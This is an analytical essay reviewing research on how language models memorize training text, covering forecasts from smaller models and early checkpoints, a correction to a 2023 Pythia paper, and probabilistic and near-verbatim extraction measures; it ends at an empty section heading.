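The paper's title describes memorization as emergent. Language model researchers call an ability emergent when a large model's performance differs substantially from what the trend across smaller models would suggest. A common example is a task on which small models score close to zero but a larger model does well.

Biderman and colleagues adapt the term "emergent" to memorization, while granting that their situation is "not totally analogous". They call memorization emergent when a large model memorizes data in a way that smaller models' memorization does not predict. They report evidence of "emergent" or "semi-emergent" behaviour and call for tests on models larger than 12B parameters.

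The cross-size results show little emergence in the usual sense of the word. The number of memorized sequences grows smoothly with model size, and recall rises at each step from 70M to 6.9B without a sudden jump. The 12B model does not memorize any type of text that small models cannot. Recollection makes up a larger share of its memorized set, but the 70M model already recollects some sequences.

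The 12B model memorized 95.6% of the sequences that the 70M model memorized, along with others. This overlap is also evidence that larger models don't memorize text in a qualitatively different way. If they did, we would expect them to miss much of what the small models memorized. The overlap is roughly what would happen if sequences differed in how hard they are to memorize and each larger model could memorize slightly harder ones.

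The narrower definition fits the results better, but which sequences count as emergent then depends on the smaller model used as the predictor. The 70M model failed to memorize about 80% of the sequences that the 12B model memorized, compared with 45% for the 1.4B model and 21% for the 6.9B model. The same sequence can be emergent relative to one model but not relative to a slightly larger one, so emergence depends more on which two models are compared than on the sequence itself.

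The definition also requires that the additional sequences be unpredictable from smaller models' behaviour, and the test does not establish that. It considers only whether the small model reproduced all 32 tokens. A sequence with 31 correct tokens counts the same as one with none, so the test could not detect whether near misses help predict which sequences the larger model memorizes.

Near-containment does not prove that the order in which larger models memorize sequences is predictable. It describes only the 0.33% of sequences that the 70M model memorized, not the order of the remaining 99.67%. The 12B model's other 1.9 million memorized sequences could be the ones that the 70M model came closest to reproducing, or they could be scattered among the rest, with nothing in the 70M model's output to distinguish them. Precision and recall would be the same in both cases.

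## What a partly trained model says about the finished one, and which cheap run forecasts best

Small models forecast poorly mainly because they memorize so little. A partly trained checkpoint of the target model might do better because it already has the full number of parameters. If the checkpoint reproduces a passage it shouldn't, the engineer can also stop the run and save the rest of the compute. Biderman and colleagues tested forecasts from checkpoints of the 6.9B and 12B models.

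*Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* compares six checkpoints, trained on between 23 million and 126 million sequences, with the finished model, which was trained on 146 million. It scores all six on only the first 23 million sequences, because the earliest checkpoint had not trained on any others. The precision and recall below are the paper's results for the 12B model. I calculated the second and last columns from its figures.

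| Sequences seen | Share of the full run | Precision | Recall | Size of memorized set relative to the finished model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 million | 16% | 0.918 | 0.500 | 0.545 |
| 44 million | 30% | 0.915 | 0.575 | 0.628 |
| 65 million | 45% | 0.913 | 0.641 | 0.702 |
| 85 million | 58% | 0.911 | 0.711 | 0.780 |
| 105 million | 72% | 0.916 | 0.809 | 0.883 |
| 126 million | 86% | 0.943 | 0.916 | 0.971 |

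Partly trained models show the same pattern as small models. The finished model nearly always memorizes the sequences a checkpoint has memorized, but the first checkpoint misses half of what the finished model memorizes. Recall doesn't pass 0.9 until training has used 86% of the compute. The results are similar for the 6.9B model, where recall rises from 0.513 to 0.918, and for the deduplicated 12B model, where it rises from 0.523 to 0.920. Neither differs from the table by more than about 0.02 at any checkpoint.

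If the model has not memorized a passage at the first checkpoint, the chance that the finished model memorizes it falls from 1 in 62 to about 1 in 122. The chance falls to 1 in 211 if the model has not memorized the passage at 58% of the way through training, and to 1 in 723 if it has not done so at 86%. These odds are calculated by assuming that the 12B model's overall memorization rate of 1.62% also holds for the first 23 million sequences.

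### The 2023 correction

The first public draft, from April 2023, reached the opposite conclusion. Its table for the 12B model has the same twelve numbers but with the two columns swapped, so the first checkpoint appeared to have a recall of 0.918 and a precision of 0.500. Biderman and colleagues therefore told engineers that if an early checkpoint had not memorized a sequence, they could rely on the finished model not memorizing it either. They listed this among the paper's main findings.

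In May 2023, Biderman and colleagues released a corrected version of their paper, in which they attributed their earlier conclusion to an error in the analysis code and reversed it. In the version published at the NeurIPS conference that year, they call checkpoints "similarly ineffective predictors" after adjusting for compute, and thank three readers for identifying errors.

By the draft's numbers, an engineer who got a clean result after 16% of training would still have faced a risk of about 1 in 730. The corrected risk is six times as high.

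The draft's text also conflicts with its table. A precision of 0.500 would mean that the finished model had lost half of the sequences it had memorized at the first checkpoint. But Biderman and colleagues wrote that the 12B model lost only about 10% of them by the second checkpoint and later regained those, which fits a precision of 0.918 far better. The wrong columns also imply that the 12B model had memorized 1.8 times as many of these sequences after a sixth of its training as at the end.

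The draft's conclusion was still circulating in 2026, after the published version had corrected it. A copy of EleutherAI's web page for the 2023 paper by Biderman and colleagues, dated 30 June 2026, still has the draft's abstract, in which checkpoints predict better than smaller fully trained models. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, September 2026) summarizes the 2023 paper as finding that memorization is predictable during training, which is closer to the draft than to the published version.

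### What enters and leaves the memorized set

The finished 12B model memorized about 373,000 of the first 23 million sequences (1.62%). At the first checkpoint it had memorized about 203,000, of which it retained 186,000 and lost 17,000 by the end of training. It also memorized another 186,000 after that checkpoint. (All of these counts are calculated.) The model therefore gained about eleven times as many sequences as it lost over this stretch, which is why recall is so low.

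A model can memorize a sequence tens of millions of sequences after training on it. This can happen because copies or near-copies turn up later in the data, or because the model improves in general until it can fill in the last few tokens it used to get wrong. The published figures don't separate these two causes. The deduplicated 12B model went through about half of its training text a second time late in the run, but its recall figures rose at almost the same pace as the ordinary model's. This suggests that seeing the same sequence again is not the main cause, but the evidence is weak because the ordinary Pile also contains plenty of repeated text.

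Precision is almost flat between the checkpoints at 23 million and 105 million training sequences. The finished model lacks 8.2% of what the first checkpoint had memorized and 5.7% of what the last one had memorized, only 20 million training sequences before the end. If the model forgot steadily, the first checkpoint would have by far the lowest precision, because its memorized set had the longest time to decay, so most of the loss can't be slow decay. More likely, small changes to the parameters keep moving borderline sequences in and out of the memorized set.

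The 12B model failed to memorize 11.6% of the sequences that the 6.9B model memorized. A good part of that mismatch may have nothing to do with size, since the 12B model's memorized set also differs from that of one of its own late checkpoints by about 5.7%.

Eichin and colleagues found more direct evidence of borderline cases. When they drew sequences from the 2023 team's published lists of memorized text and ran the same test on the same models, 10–20% failed. Only a small fraction of the tokens differed, and they attribute the mismatches to small numerical differences between hardware and software. A sequence that drops out of the memorized set because of such differences can certainly also drop out after training on another 20 million sequences.

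Some forgetting is real, however, and Eichin and colleagues offer an explanation. They followed 128 sequences for each of six Pythia models, from 160M to 6.9B. The finished model had memorized half of them, split evenly between *recited* sequences, which occur more than five times in the training data, and the rarer *recollected* ones. The other half were controls with similar duplication counts that it had not memorized.

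The method compares the direction in which the parameters would have to move to make a sequence more probable with the direction in which a training step on other text moves them. If the two agree, the step helps the model recite the sequence, and if they oppose each other, it makes the sequence harder to recite. If they are at right angles, the step has almost no effect. In the 1B model, steps on other data began to work against the recited sequences after about step 256 of 143,000, and did so increasingly until the end of training. These steps kept overwriting the sequences, and only training on further copies could restore them. The recollected sequences needed no such repair because the effect of other data on them stayed close to zero on average.

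The controls were also close to zero, so resistance to overwriting can't distinguish recollected sequences from rare ones that the model never memorizes. The two groups differed in how strongly each sequence responded to its own training. Agreement between directions, where 1 is perfect, was about 0.25 for recollected sequences, 0.18 for controls, and between 0.3 and 0.4 for recited sequences.

The overwriting weakened as model size increased, which would help larger models retain more. But each group had only 32 sequences per model. Eichin and colleagues also had to simulate the training steps because the Pythia team did not release the internal state of its optimizer (the procedure that turns gradients into parameter changes).

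Exact reproduction tends to come late in training. Halfway through, the 1B model could exactly reproduce only about half of the memorized sample, although its error on these sequences had separated from its error on the controls within the first 1% of training. Some gradient measurements also help predict memorization early in a run.

### Whether position in the training data matters

A forecast from the first 23 million sequences is more useful if those sequences behave like the rest. When Biderman and colleagues released the Pythia suite, they had expected a model to memorize text seen late in training more than early text, because it has less time to absorb the late text into its general knowledge.

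To test this, they counted the memorized sequences in each batch of 512, in training order. If memorized sequences occur independently and at a constant rate, these counts should follow a Poisson distribution, with an average of about 8.3 per batch at a rate of 1.62%. The 12B model's counts fitted this distribution extremely well, both with and without deduplication, and they concluded that training order has little impact on memorization.

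This is good evidence against a large effect, but it doesn't rule out a modest one. If the average rose steadily from 7.5 memorized sequences per batch at the start of training to 9.1 at the end, the variance of the counts would be less than 3% higher than a pure Poisson process predicts. That difference would be hard to see in a plot of the overall distribution.

*Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022) reports a similar result from an earlier experiment. Researchers inserted a batch of held-out text into training, then continued training without it and tracked how much of it the model could still recall. The lowest share the model fell to, which they call the forgetting baseline, was higher for larger models and hardly changed whether they inserted the batch at the 14th, 39th or 63rd pass through the data. But those models were trained on dozens of passes through a small dataset, whereas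 the Pythia models were trained on about one pass through theirs.

Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, reached a different conclusion about Pythia itself. They define memorization as the effect of training on a text, compared with what the model would have done without it. Nobody can observe the model that skipped a given batch, so they borrowed a method from economics called difference-in-differences:

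effect = (change on the training batch) − (change on held-out text)

Both changes are measured in log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to a text, from just before the model trained on the batch to some later checkpoint. Suppose the log-likelihood rises by 30 on the batch and by 25 on text that the model never saw. General improvement then explains 25 of the increase, and the effect of training on the batch is 5. Lesci and colleagues applied this method to about 14,300 training sequences and 2,000 held-out ones, using the deduplicated models during their first pass through the data.

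Every batch left some trace immediately after the model trained on it, and these traces were stronger early in the run. By the end of the first pass, however, many were no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, and the strongest came from the most recent batches. Lesci and colleagues suggest that this happens because the learning rate starts high and declines. Early steps change the model strongly, but the steps that follow are still large and overwrite those changes. Text near the end has a weaker initial effect, but little training follows to overwrite it.

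Lesci and colleagues attribute the conflict with the Pythia result to differences in metrics and statistics. That seems right, because the two studies measure different things. The 32-token test identifies the 1.62% of sequences that the model can reproduce verbatim, most of which are heavily duplicated. Copies of these sequences appear throughout training, so the position of any one copy matters little. Lesci and colleagues measured the lasting effect of a single exposure, averaged over ordinary text, most of which the model can't reproduce.

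For a rare passage, their result is probably the better guide. It agrees with the experiment by Wei and colleagues, in which models forgot inserted passages if all the copies came in the first quarter of training. Eichin and colleagues found rare sequences that were safe from overwriting, but this doesn't contradict the result, because they selected those sequences from text that the finished model had memorized, which excluded any it had forgotten.

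Lesci and colleagues also report that memorization in larger models can be predicted from smaller ones, for example in the 12B model from the 410M model. This is consistent with the cross-size results because the prediction is about averages, specifically how strongly a model retains the batches from one part of training at a later point in training. Two models can agree closely on that and still memorize different sequences within every batch.

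### Which forecast is better for the same compute

The table lists finished small models and 12B checkpoints together in order of training compute, calculated from the published parameter counts (without embeddings) and sequence counts.

| Predictor model | Cost relative to the full 12B run | Recall for the 12B model |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0B, finished | 7% | 0.512 |
| 1.4B, finished | 11% | 0.554 |
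| 12B after 23 million sequences | 16% | 0.500 |
| 2.8B, finished | 22% | 0.658 |
| 12B after 44 million | 30% | 0.575 |
| 12B after 65 million | 45% | 0.641 |
| 6.9B, finished | 57% | 0.795 |
| 12B after 85 million | 58% | 0.711 |
| 12B after 105 million | 72% | 0.809 |

Finished smaller models predict what the finished 12B model memorized better than partly trained 12B checkpoints do in every comparison. The cleanest comparison is between the 6.9B model and the 12B checkpoint at 58% of training, which took nearly the same compute. The 6.9B model finds 79.5% of what the finished 12B model memorized, and the checkpoint finds 71.1%. The 2.8B model also does better than the 12B checkpoint at 45%, which took twice as much compute. The earliest 12B checkpoint took about 1.5 times as much compute as the finished 1.4B model and has lower recall. The draft's abstract wrongly said that the checkpoints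 did better.

The comparison is imperfect because the figures for finished models cover all 146 million sequences, while those for checkpoints cover only the first 23 million. If a sequence's position in the training data has little effect on whether models recite it, the first 23 million are a fair sample of the rest. But the mismatch still makes the checkpoints look more useful than they are. After 23 million sequences, the 12B model has not yet trained on the remaining 84% of the data, so it can't usefully predict which of those sequences will be memorized, except where their text also occurs earlier, whereas a finished small model has trained on all the data.

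The number of sequences each model memorized again explains most of the result. The 6.9B model memorized 90% as many sequences as the 12B model, while the checkpoint that used the same compute memorized only 78% as many. The checkpoint's predictions are slightly more precise (0.911 against 0.884), but not by enough to make up for there being fewer of them.

More surprisingly, the 12B model's first checkpoint predicts which sequences the finished model memorizes no better than the finished 1.0B model, which has a fourteenth of the parameters. The two predictors each memorized about 55% as many sequences as the finished 12B model, and their precision is 0.918 and 0.931, respectively. This suggests that how well a predictor does depends mostly on how much it has memorized, and little on whether it shares the target's size or starting values.

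The learning rate may put checkpoints at a further disadvantage. A checkpoint at 58% of training has not been through the full decline of its learning rate, as a finished small model has. If high learning rates overwrite earlier text, as Lesci and colleagues think, a 12B run planned to end after 85 million sequences might memorize more than a checkpoint from the middle of a longer run. Biderman and colleagues did not include such a run, so this is a guess.

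A small model and a checkpoint of the large one can also differ in total cost, even when they take the same compute to train. If the engineer trains a 6.9B test model and it passes, they still have to pay for the full 12B run. A checkpoint that passes is already part of that run, so the only extra expense is the test itself. On the other hand, Biderman and colleagues point out that a finished small model is also useful for applications where a large one would be too expensive. The small model is the better tool for deciding whether to start the large run, and once that run is under way, there is little reason not to test its checkpoints as well.

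### The scaling curves

Biderman and colleagues also compared partly trained models of every size, plotting the compute each had used against how well it predicted which sequences the finished 12B model memorized. At very low budgets, larger models trained briefly had higher recall than smaller models trained for longer. From about 1% of the full run's compute, all sizes did about equally well for the same budget. From about 10%, the best predictor was the smallest model that could use up the budget.

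The first of these findings rests on few models. If the curves use the same checkpoints as the tables, the earliest 1.0B checkpoint uses 1.1% of the full run's compute, so the comparison below 1% involves only the 70M, 160M and 410M models. Lesci and colleagues also found that the two smallest were worse predictors of the 12B model, and they cite other work reporting that both had unstable training. The earliest 12B checkpoint uses 16% of the compute, so the curves don't show how well a 12B model would predict after only 1% or 5% of its run.

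Neither precision nor recall gave a straight line on logarithmic axes, unlike the results in most earlier work on scaling. Researchers usually hope for a straight line because they can extend it to larger models. Precision was the more unusual of the two, with the partly trained 12B model far out of line with all the others. Part of this is unavoidable, because the 12B checkpoints are turning into the model they predict, so their precision must reach 1 at the end of the run. Among finished smaller models, precision falls as size increases.

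The curves therefore describe one target model well enough to choose between test runs, but they don't give a formula for a 100-billion-parameter target. Repeating the analysis with twice as many matching tokens showed the same pattern.

### The advice, and where it stops working

Based on these curves, the published paper by Biderman and colleagues recommends that test budgets above about 1% of the full run go to the smallest model that can use the budget without training on more tokens than the final run will. With a budget of 11%, for example, that means training a 1.4B model to the end rather than completing about half of a 2.8B run or a fifth of a 6.9B run. The April draft had recommended training as large a model as the budget allowed, for a small number of steps. Even the fully trained 1.4B model has a recall of only 0.554.

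Both versions also advise engineers to move the sensitive sequences to the beginning of the training data, so that even an early checkpoint has been trained on them. The idea first appeared with the release of the Pythia suite. Biderman and colleagues reasoned that if order hardly affects memorization, moving a passage lets engineers find out sooner whether it will be memorized, though it doesn't make the passage safer. Lesci and colleagues recommend the same placement because they think order does matter, and that a model is more likely to forget what it was trained on early.

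If Lesci and colleagues are right, placing rare passages early in training protects them but makes the early test harder to interpret. A checkpoint might reproduce a passage that the finished model would not, leading the engineer to abandon a run that would have turned out fine. The published precision figures all come from runs that gave sensitive text no special position in the training order, so nobody knows how many such false alarms to expect. A clean early result isn't reassuring either, because among the sequences the first checkpoint had already seen, it missed half of those the finished model memorized.

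Early placement also doesn't help a test model that trains to the end, since that model sees the whole dataset anyway. It helps only when the engineer stops training early, and above about 10% of the full budget, the curves indicate that training to the end is the better choice.

The engineer also has to find the sensitive text before moving it. Whatever a filter for personal information misses stays where it is in the training order. Moving one copy of a passage leaves any others in place, and later copies keep a memorized passage from being overwritten. The advice is therefore more practical for a known set of copyrighted books than for phone numbers scattered across millions of web pages.

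## How an all-or-nothing test hides a graded signal

The Pythia study's test requires all 32 tokens to match, so it treats a near miss like a complete failure. Some of the low recall could therefore come from the test rather than from what the models have stored.

### Why a small gain per token looks like a jump

Suppose a model gets each token of a passage right with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that it gets all 32 right is q³², which rises very steeply as q approaches 1:

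| Chance of getting each token right | Average number right out of 32 | Chance of getting all 32 right | Chance of getting 64 in a row right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 25.6 | 0.08% | 0.00006% |
| 0.90 | 28.8 | 3.4% | 0.1% |
| 0.95 | 30.4 | 19% | 3.8% |
| 0.98 | 31.4 | 52% | 27% |
| 0.99 | 31.7 | 72% | 53% |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.95 to 0.99 adds little more than one correct token on average, but it nearly quadruples the chance of an exact match. If a small model scored 0.95 on a group of passages and a large model scored 0.99, the small model would memorize 19 in 100 and the large one 72. The small model would then identify at most 27% of the passages the large one memorizes, although their average scores would differ by only four percentage points. An engineer who looked at the small model's scores would consider the whole group risky, but one who used the yes-or-no test would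 clear most of it.

### The spike at a score of 1

Biderman and colleagues started from a similar assumption, that a language model gets each successive token right at a constant rate, which depends mainly on its size. The number of sequences should then fall roughly exponentially as the score rises. They worried that sequences that barely passed the 32-token test would therefore dominate the memorized set.

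The 12B model's scores instead have a large spike at exactly 1. A constant rate would also produce a spike, because sequences that would have kept matching for 50 or 500 tokens all score 1, but a smaller one. Biderman and colleagues concluded that the distribution has a thick tail, meaning that a typical memorized sequence continues well beyond the 32 tokens tested.

If each model predicted tokens correctly at a single rate for all text, doubling the number of tokens that must match would square the share of sequences it memorized. The 70M model's memorized set would then have shrunk from 20.6% of the size of the 12B model's to 4.2%. In the reported results, it shrank only to 14.8%.

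A single rate per model is therefore wrong, but the threshold argument can still hold if the rate differs between passages. For most text, q is far too low for 32 correct tokens in a row, and for a small share it is close to 1. Suppose that 2% of passages had a q of 0.99 in a large model and 0.95 in a small one, and that neither model could reproduce any of the rest. The large model would memorize 1.45% of all passages and the small one 0.39%, close to the 1.62% and 0.33% of the 12B and 70M models. But even this version does not fit the results of the longer test, because it would shrink the small model's set from 27% to 7% of the large model's. The 70M model must predict the tokens of many of its memorized sequences almost perfectly, which also fits its high precision.

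A small gain per token turns a borderline passage into a memorized one, but the spike shows that much of the memorized set isn't borderline. We don't know whether the 70M model came close to memorizing the sequences it missed, because Biderman and colleagues plot the score distribution only for the 12B model.

The memorization score would be an imperfect way to find out, because errors are not independent in practice. After one wrong token, a model often continues with different text, which lowers the score even if the model would have got every other token right. A passage that diverges at the fifth token can score close to zero, while one that diverges at the thirtieth scores above 0.9, although the model made only one real mistake in each.

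Giving the model the true preceding tokens at every step avoids this problem. Eichin and colleagues did this for their sample and found that after 10,000 of 143,000 training steps, the 1B model already ranked the correct token first more than 80% of the time on sequences it would later memorize, almost double the rate on the controls. At 80% per token, the chance of an exact match is less than one in a thousand under the simple model above, so the strict test would miss nearly all of this early progress.

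### When the same model fails its own test

The test is also sensitive to noise, because a single token can change the result. Eichin and colleagues repeated the test on the published sequences and 10–20% failed, so they questioned whether it gives a robust definition of memorization.

Very little noise can produce a failure rate that high. If each token had an independent chance of changing, a rate of 0.3% per token would make 10% of sequences fail, and 0.7% would make 20% fail. As Cooper and colleagues describe, computers round the numbers inside a model slightly differently depending on how the software organizes the calculation. When two tokens have nearly the same probability, rounding can change which one ranks higher, and therefore which one greedy decoding picks.

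This noise can't explain why small models miss so much. The 70M model misses 80% of what the 12B model memorized, several times the mismatch that Eichin and colleagues found. The noise matters more for precision. The 12B model lacks 11.6% of the sequences the 6.9B model memorized, and the same Pythia model's results can differ by that much on different equipment.

But the 10–20% figure may not apply to the full lists. Eichin and colleagues left out code and repeating patterns, which are probably among the easiest sequences to reproduce, so the sequences they kept may include more borderline cases. The 2023 team's own results also seem less noisy, since the 12B model lost only about 6% of its memorized set between its last tested checkpoint and the end of training. The larger mismatch matters mainly to an engineer who tests the small model with one software setup and the large model with another.

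### Measuring the chance of producing a passage

Deployed models often don't use greedy decoding. They sample, which means that they choose the next token at random, with more probable tokens chosen more often. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore replaced the yes-or-no outcome with the probability that sampling produces the passage:

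p = P(first token) × P(second token, given the first) × … × P(last token, given all before it)

These probabilities also depend on the prompt. A single forward pass over the true text gives all of them, so measuring them takes no more compute than the greedy test. Hayes and colleagues used top-40 sampling, in which the model chooses only among the 40 most probable tokens at each step.

In one of their examples, the 12B Pythia model was given the first 50 tokens of a training passage and reproduced the next 36 correctly. It ranked the true 37th token second, so greedy decoding took a different token and never returned to the passage. With the correct token in place, the model would have ranked every remaining token of the passage first. The passage fails the strict test for memorization, even though sampling produces all 50 tokens of the continuation 16.2% of the time.

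A person can also ask more than once. The chance of getting the passage at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has a 16.2% chance of producing a text on each attempt, it takes about six attempts on average to produce it, and 14 attempts give at least a 90% chance of success. If the chance per attempt is 0.1%, a 90% chance of success takes about 2,300 attempts. The acceptable risk depends on the text, and Hayes and colleagues deliberately set no general limit. Someone looking for a credit card number may be able to check each answer elsewhere, so even one success in many attempts could do harm.

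They tested 10,000 Enron emails from the Pile. Under greedy decoding, the 2.8B model reproduced 1.3% and the 12B model 3.07%. With unlimited attempts, the rates levelled off at 9.04% and 16.07%. A model might produce some text by luck with that many attempts, so they also tested the 2.8B model on emails it had not trained on. With 500,000 attempts, only 0.3% of the unseen emails had at least a 90% chance of being produced, compared with 4.4% of the training emails.

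The choice of measure can also change which model appears to memorize more. Under greedy decoding, Pythia 1B reproduced more of the emails than GPT-Neo 1.3B, but when Hayes and colleagues used probabilities, GPT-Neo had the higher rate at every number of attempts. The greedy test also doesn't always understate the risk, since the 2.8B model's greedy rate was higher than the share of emails it had at least an even chance of producing within 17 attempts.

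Probabilities are much less sensitive to rounding than greedy decoding is. If the two leading tokens have probabilities of 0.500 and 0.499, a tiny rounding difference can change which token greedy decoding picks, but it hardly changes either probability.

### Counting passages that are almost right

Probabilistic extraction as described so far requires every token to match. Cooper and colleagues extended it to near-verbatim extraction. They prompted models with 50 tokens and accepted any 50-token continuation within five edits of the original, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token. The near-verbatim probability is the total probability of all these continuations.

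The near-copies of a passage can't be checked one by one. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than a trillion ways to replace just two tokens out of 50. Random sampling also takes a lot of computation, since a reliable estimate of a probability near 0.1% requires about 100,000 samples per passage. Cooper and colleagues instead used beam search, which keeps 20 partial continuations at a time. At each step, it extends each of them by each of the 40 most probable next tokens and keeps the 20 most probable results. After the last step, it adds up the probabilities of the finished continuations that are close enough to the original. The total can miss some acceptable versions, but it is never higher than the true probability, and computing it takes about as much work as generating 20 samples.

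A passage counted as extractable if its probability reached 0.1%. This threshold is strict, because a 50-token passage can reach it only if the model gives the correct tokens a geometric mean probability of at least about 0.87. None of 2,000 emails from outside the Pile reached it in any of the four Pythia models tested. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* likewise sets the threshold by testing text that the model did not train on.

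The measured extraction rate for OLMo 2 32B on 10,000 Wikipedia entries from its training data depended heavily on the method. Greedy decoding reproduced 0.61% of the entries exactly. The rate rose to 1.61% with exact probabilistic extraction and to 2.57% with near-verbatim extraction.

Strict matching misses some of the extra passages for trivial reasons. The copy of *The Great Gatsby* that Cooper and colleagues used has a typo, "whe Daisy" for "when Daisy". Llama 2 70B could not reproduce the typo under top-40 sampling, so its probability of producing that passage exactly was zero. But it had at least an 86% chance of producing the passage with small differences, most often by correcting the typo.

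For Pythia, near misses were particularly common in the small models. Cooper and colleagues calculated how much of each extractable email's near-verbatim probability belonged to the exact text. The median was 4.7% for the 1B model, 39% for the 2.8B model, 50% for the 6.9B model and 62% for the 12B model. This shift toward exact text in larger models fits the threshold argument's prediction. In Llama 2 on *The Great Gatsby*, however, the exact share fell with size, partly because the 70B model had weakly memorized many new passages.

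A positive result also hides differences. Among the *Gatsby* passages that all three Llama 2 sizes could produce at least approximately, the median probability of producing a passage near-verbatim rose from 3.7% for the 7B model to 69% for the 70B model.

### Where the prompt starts, and what stays hidden

All these measures still depend on where the prompt begins. The 2023 test prompts the model only once per training block, with the block's opening. For books, Cooper and colleagues followed *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* and used overlapping passages, starting a new one every 20 characters and recording the highest probability at each point in the book. This makes it less likely that the choice of starting point will hide a memorized passage, but *The Great Gatsby* alone required 13,390 tests. Doing the same for the whole Pile would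 take far more computation than the original study.

A better measure can find more of what a small model has memorized, but a failure to extract a passage still doesn't show that the model hasn't memorized it. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) makes this point about extraction in general and calls the available tools imprecise at best.

### What a graded forecast would change

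An engineer who wants to predict which sequences the large model will recite exactly can apply a looser test to the small model, flagging every sequence it has some chance of producing. This removes much of the limit on recall that arises because the small model recites fewer sequences exactly.

Cooper and colleagues' extraction rates for Pythia on Enron emails show how much of the signal an all-or-nothing test hides. The table gives the highest recall each model could achieve in predicting which sequences the 12B model memorizes, calculated from those rates. "Probability" means the model has at least a 0.1% chance of producing the exact text.

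| Predictor model | Greedy match for both models | Probability for both models | Probability for the predictor, greedy match for 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0B | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 2.8B | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| 6.9B | 0.74 | 0.79 | 1.00 |

Using probabilities for both models raises the limit only a little, because the 12B model's list grows too, but using them for the predictor alone raises it much more. Near-verbatim matches would raise the 1.0B model's limit further, to about 0.73. These are only upper limits, because the published rates don't show whether the extra emails are the ones the 12B model reproduces. Precision would also fall, because the 6.9B model would flag 516 of the 10,000 emails and the 12B model reproduces only 384 under greedy decoding. At least a quarter of the flagged emails would therefore be false positives.

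Biderman and colleagues did not repeat their cross-size forecast with a graded measure. Both versions of their test require an exact match, although they suggest that the memorization score may be more natural for studying how memorization develops during training. Cooper and colleagues come closer to a graded comparison across model sizes. They took passages from *The Great Gatsby* that a smaller Llama 2 model could produce approximately but not exactly, and counted how many a larger one could produce exactly. Here, "could produce" means having at least a 0.1% chance of doing so. The last three rows are calculated from their counts and rates.

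| | 7B predicting 13B | 13B predicting 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Passages the smaller model produces only approximately | 76 | 208 |
| Of these, passages the larger model produces exactly | 31 (41%) | 106 (51%) |
| Share of all passages the larger model produces exactly | 2.4% | 20.3% |
| Highest possible recall from exact matches | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Highest possible recall with near matches added | 0.60 | 0.16 |

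The paper does not name the smaller model in the second comparison, but the count of 208 fits the 13B model.

A near match from the smaller model raised the chance that the next larger model would produce the passage exactly, about 17-fold in the first comparison and 2.5-fold in the second. But counting near matches added little to recall. For this book, the 13B model could not produce even a near match, by this measure, for at least 84% of the passages that the 70B model could produce exactly.

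This is one heavily memorized book, and its overlapping passages are not independent evidence. The count also still uses a cutoff, so it groups a passage with a probability of 0.09% with one at zero. Some passages that the 13B model appeared not to know may therefore have been much more probable than the rest, but the published counts can't show whether they were.

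## What changes in the model and the data as size grows

Some sequences that a small model appears to miss count as memorized if the test accepts uncertain or slightly altered copies. The rest might be a different kind of text that only a larger model can memorize. The difference might also be due to chance, since two models of the same size, trained separately, would not memorize exactly the same text either.

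### Recited, reconstructed and recollected text

Prashanth and colleagues sort memorized text into three groups: recitation (at least six duplicates), reconstruction (simple patterns) and recollection (everything else). A model could complete reconstructed text, such as a list of section numbers that runs upward from 28-63, without having seen it. A short description of a West Bank settlement has a duplicate count of two and is an example of recollection.

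They chose six duplicates because the 12B model's perplexity, which measures how poorly it predicts a text on average, separates memorized from unmemorized sequences most clearly at that count. For heavily duplicated text, perplexity hardly separates them at all.

The counts below are theirs. The last column and the last row are arithmetic.

| Deduplicated Pythia model | Recitation | Reconstruction | Recollection | Recollection as a share of the total |
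|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 362,550 | 30,430 | 18,468 | 4.5% |
| 410M | 690,726 | 46,076 | 74,238 | 9.2% |
| 1.0B | 878,456 | 49,253 | 105,163 | 10.2% |
| 1.4B | 887,549 | 49,435 | 111,120 | 10.6% |
| 2.8B | 1,141,180 | 52,416 | 161,620 | 11.9% |
| 6.9B | 1,416,014 | 53,968 | 210,314 | 12.5% |
| 12B | 1,566,369 | 55,114 | 249,733 | 13.3% |
| Growth from 70M to 12B | 4.3 times | 1.8 times | 13.5 times | |

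Prashanth and colleagues give recollection's share in the 12B model as 11.34%, which does not match their own counts. The counts are more believable, since 11.34% would be a drop from the 6.9B model. Using the counts changes two estimates given earlier, which relied on the 11.34%. The 12B model recollected 13.5 times as many sequences as the 70M model, not eleven times as many, and the 70M model's recall for recollected sequences can be at most 7.4%, not 9%.

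The same mismatch affects a claim about training. Prashanth and colleagues report that reconstruction rose suddenly over the last seventh of the 12B model's training run, and suggest that the model had learned more complex templates. In the counts, however, reconstruction stayed at about 3% of the memorized set.

Larger models memorize a different mix of text. But recollection starts from such a small base that it makes up only 16% of the net increase in memorized sequences from the 70M to the 12B model. Recitation makes up 82%, so most of what the larger model adds is frequently repeated text, a kind small models also memorize. Excluding recollection from both models' memorized sets raises the limit on the 70M model's recall only from 22.0% to 24.2%.

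For an engineer worried about rare text, the difference is much larger. Dividing each model's count by the 12B model's gives the highest possible recall for each category:

| Predictor model | Reconstruction | Recitation | Recollection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 55% | 23% | 7% |
| 1.0B | 89% | 56% | 42% |
| 6.9B | 98% | 90% | 84% |

The categories are approximate, and some of the code classed as recollection is patterned enough to belong with reconstruction. The mix also changes during training as well as with model size. In the 12B run, recollection's share of the memorized set rose from 10.9% after 16% of training to 13.3% at the end.

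Chen and colleagues divided memorized text by form instead of frequency and found a stronger shift. Their categories were structural text such as code and mathematics, semi-structural text such as legal documents, and free text. Free text made up 5.5% of what Pythia 1B memorized and 8.6% of what Pythia 12B memorized. In the OpenLLaMA models, its share rose from 21.9% at 3B to 28.1% at 13B. They suggest that larger models memorize more natural language because they understand it better.

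They also write that larger models stop adding structural text, but their totals don't support this for OpenLLaMA. Multiplying the shares by the totals gives about 22% more structural text in the 13B model than in the 3B model, and about 76% more free text. Free text makes up roughly 45% of the increase. A small OpenLLaMA model would therefore be a poor predictor of how much ordinary prose a larger one recites.

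### Room to store text, and the speed of storing it

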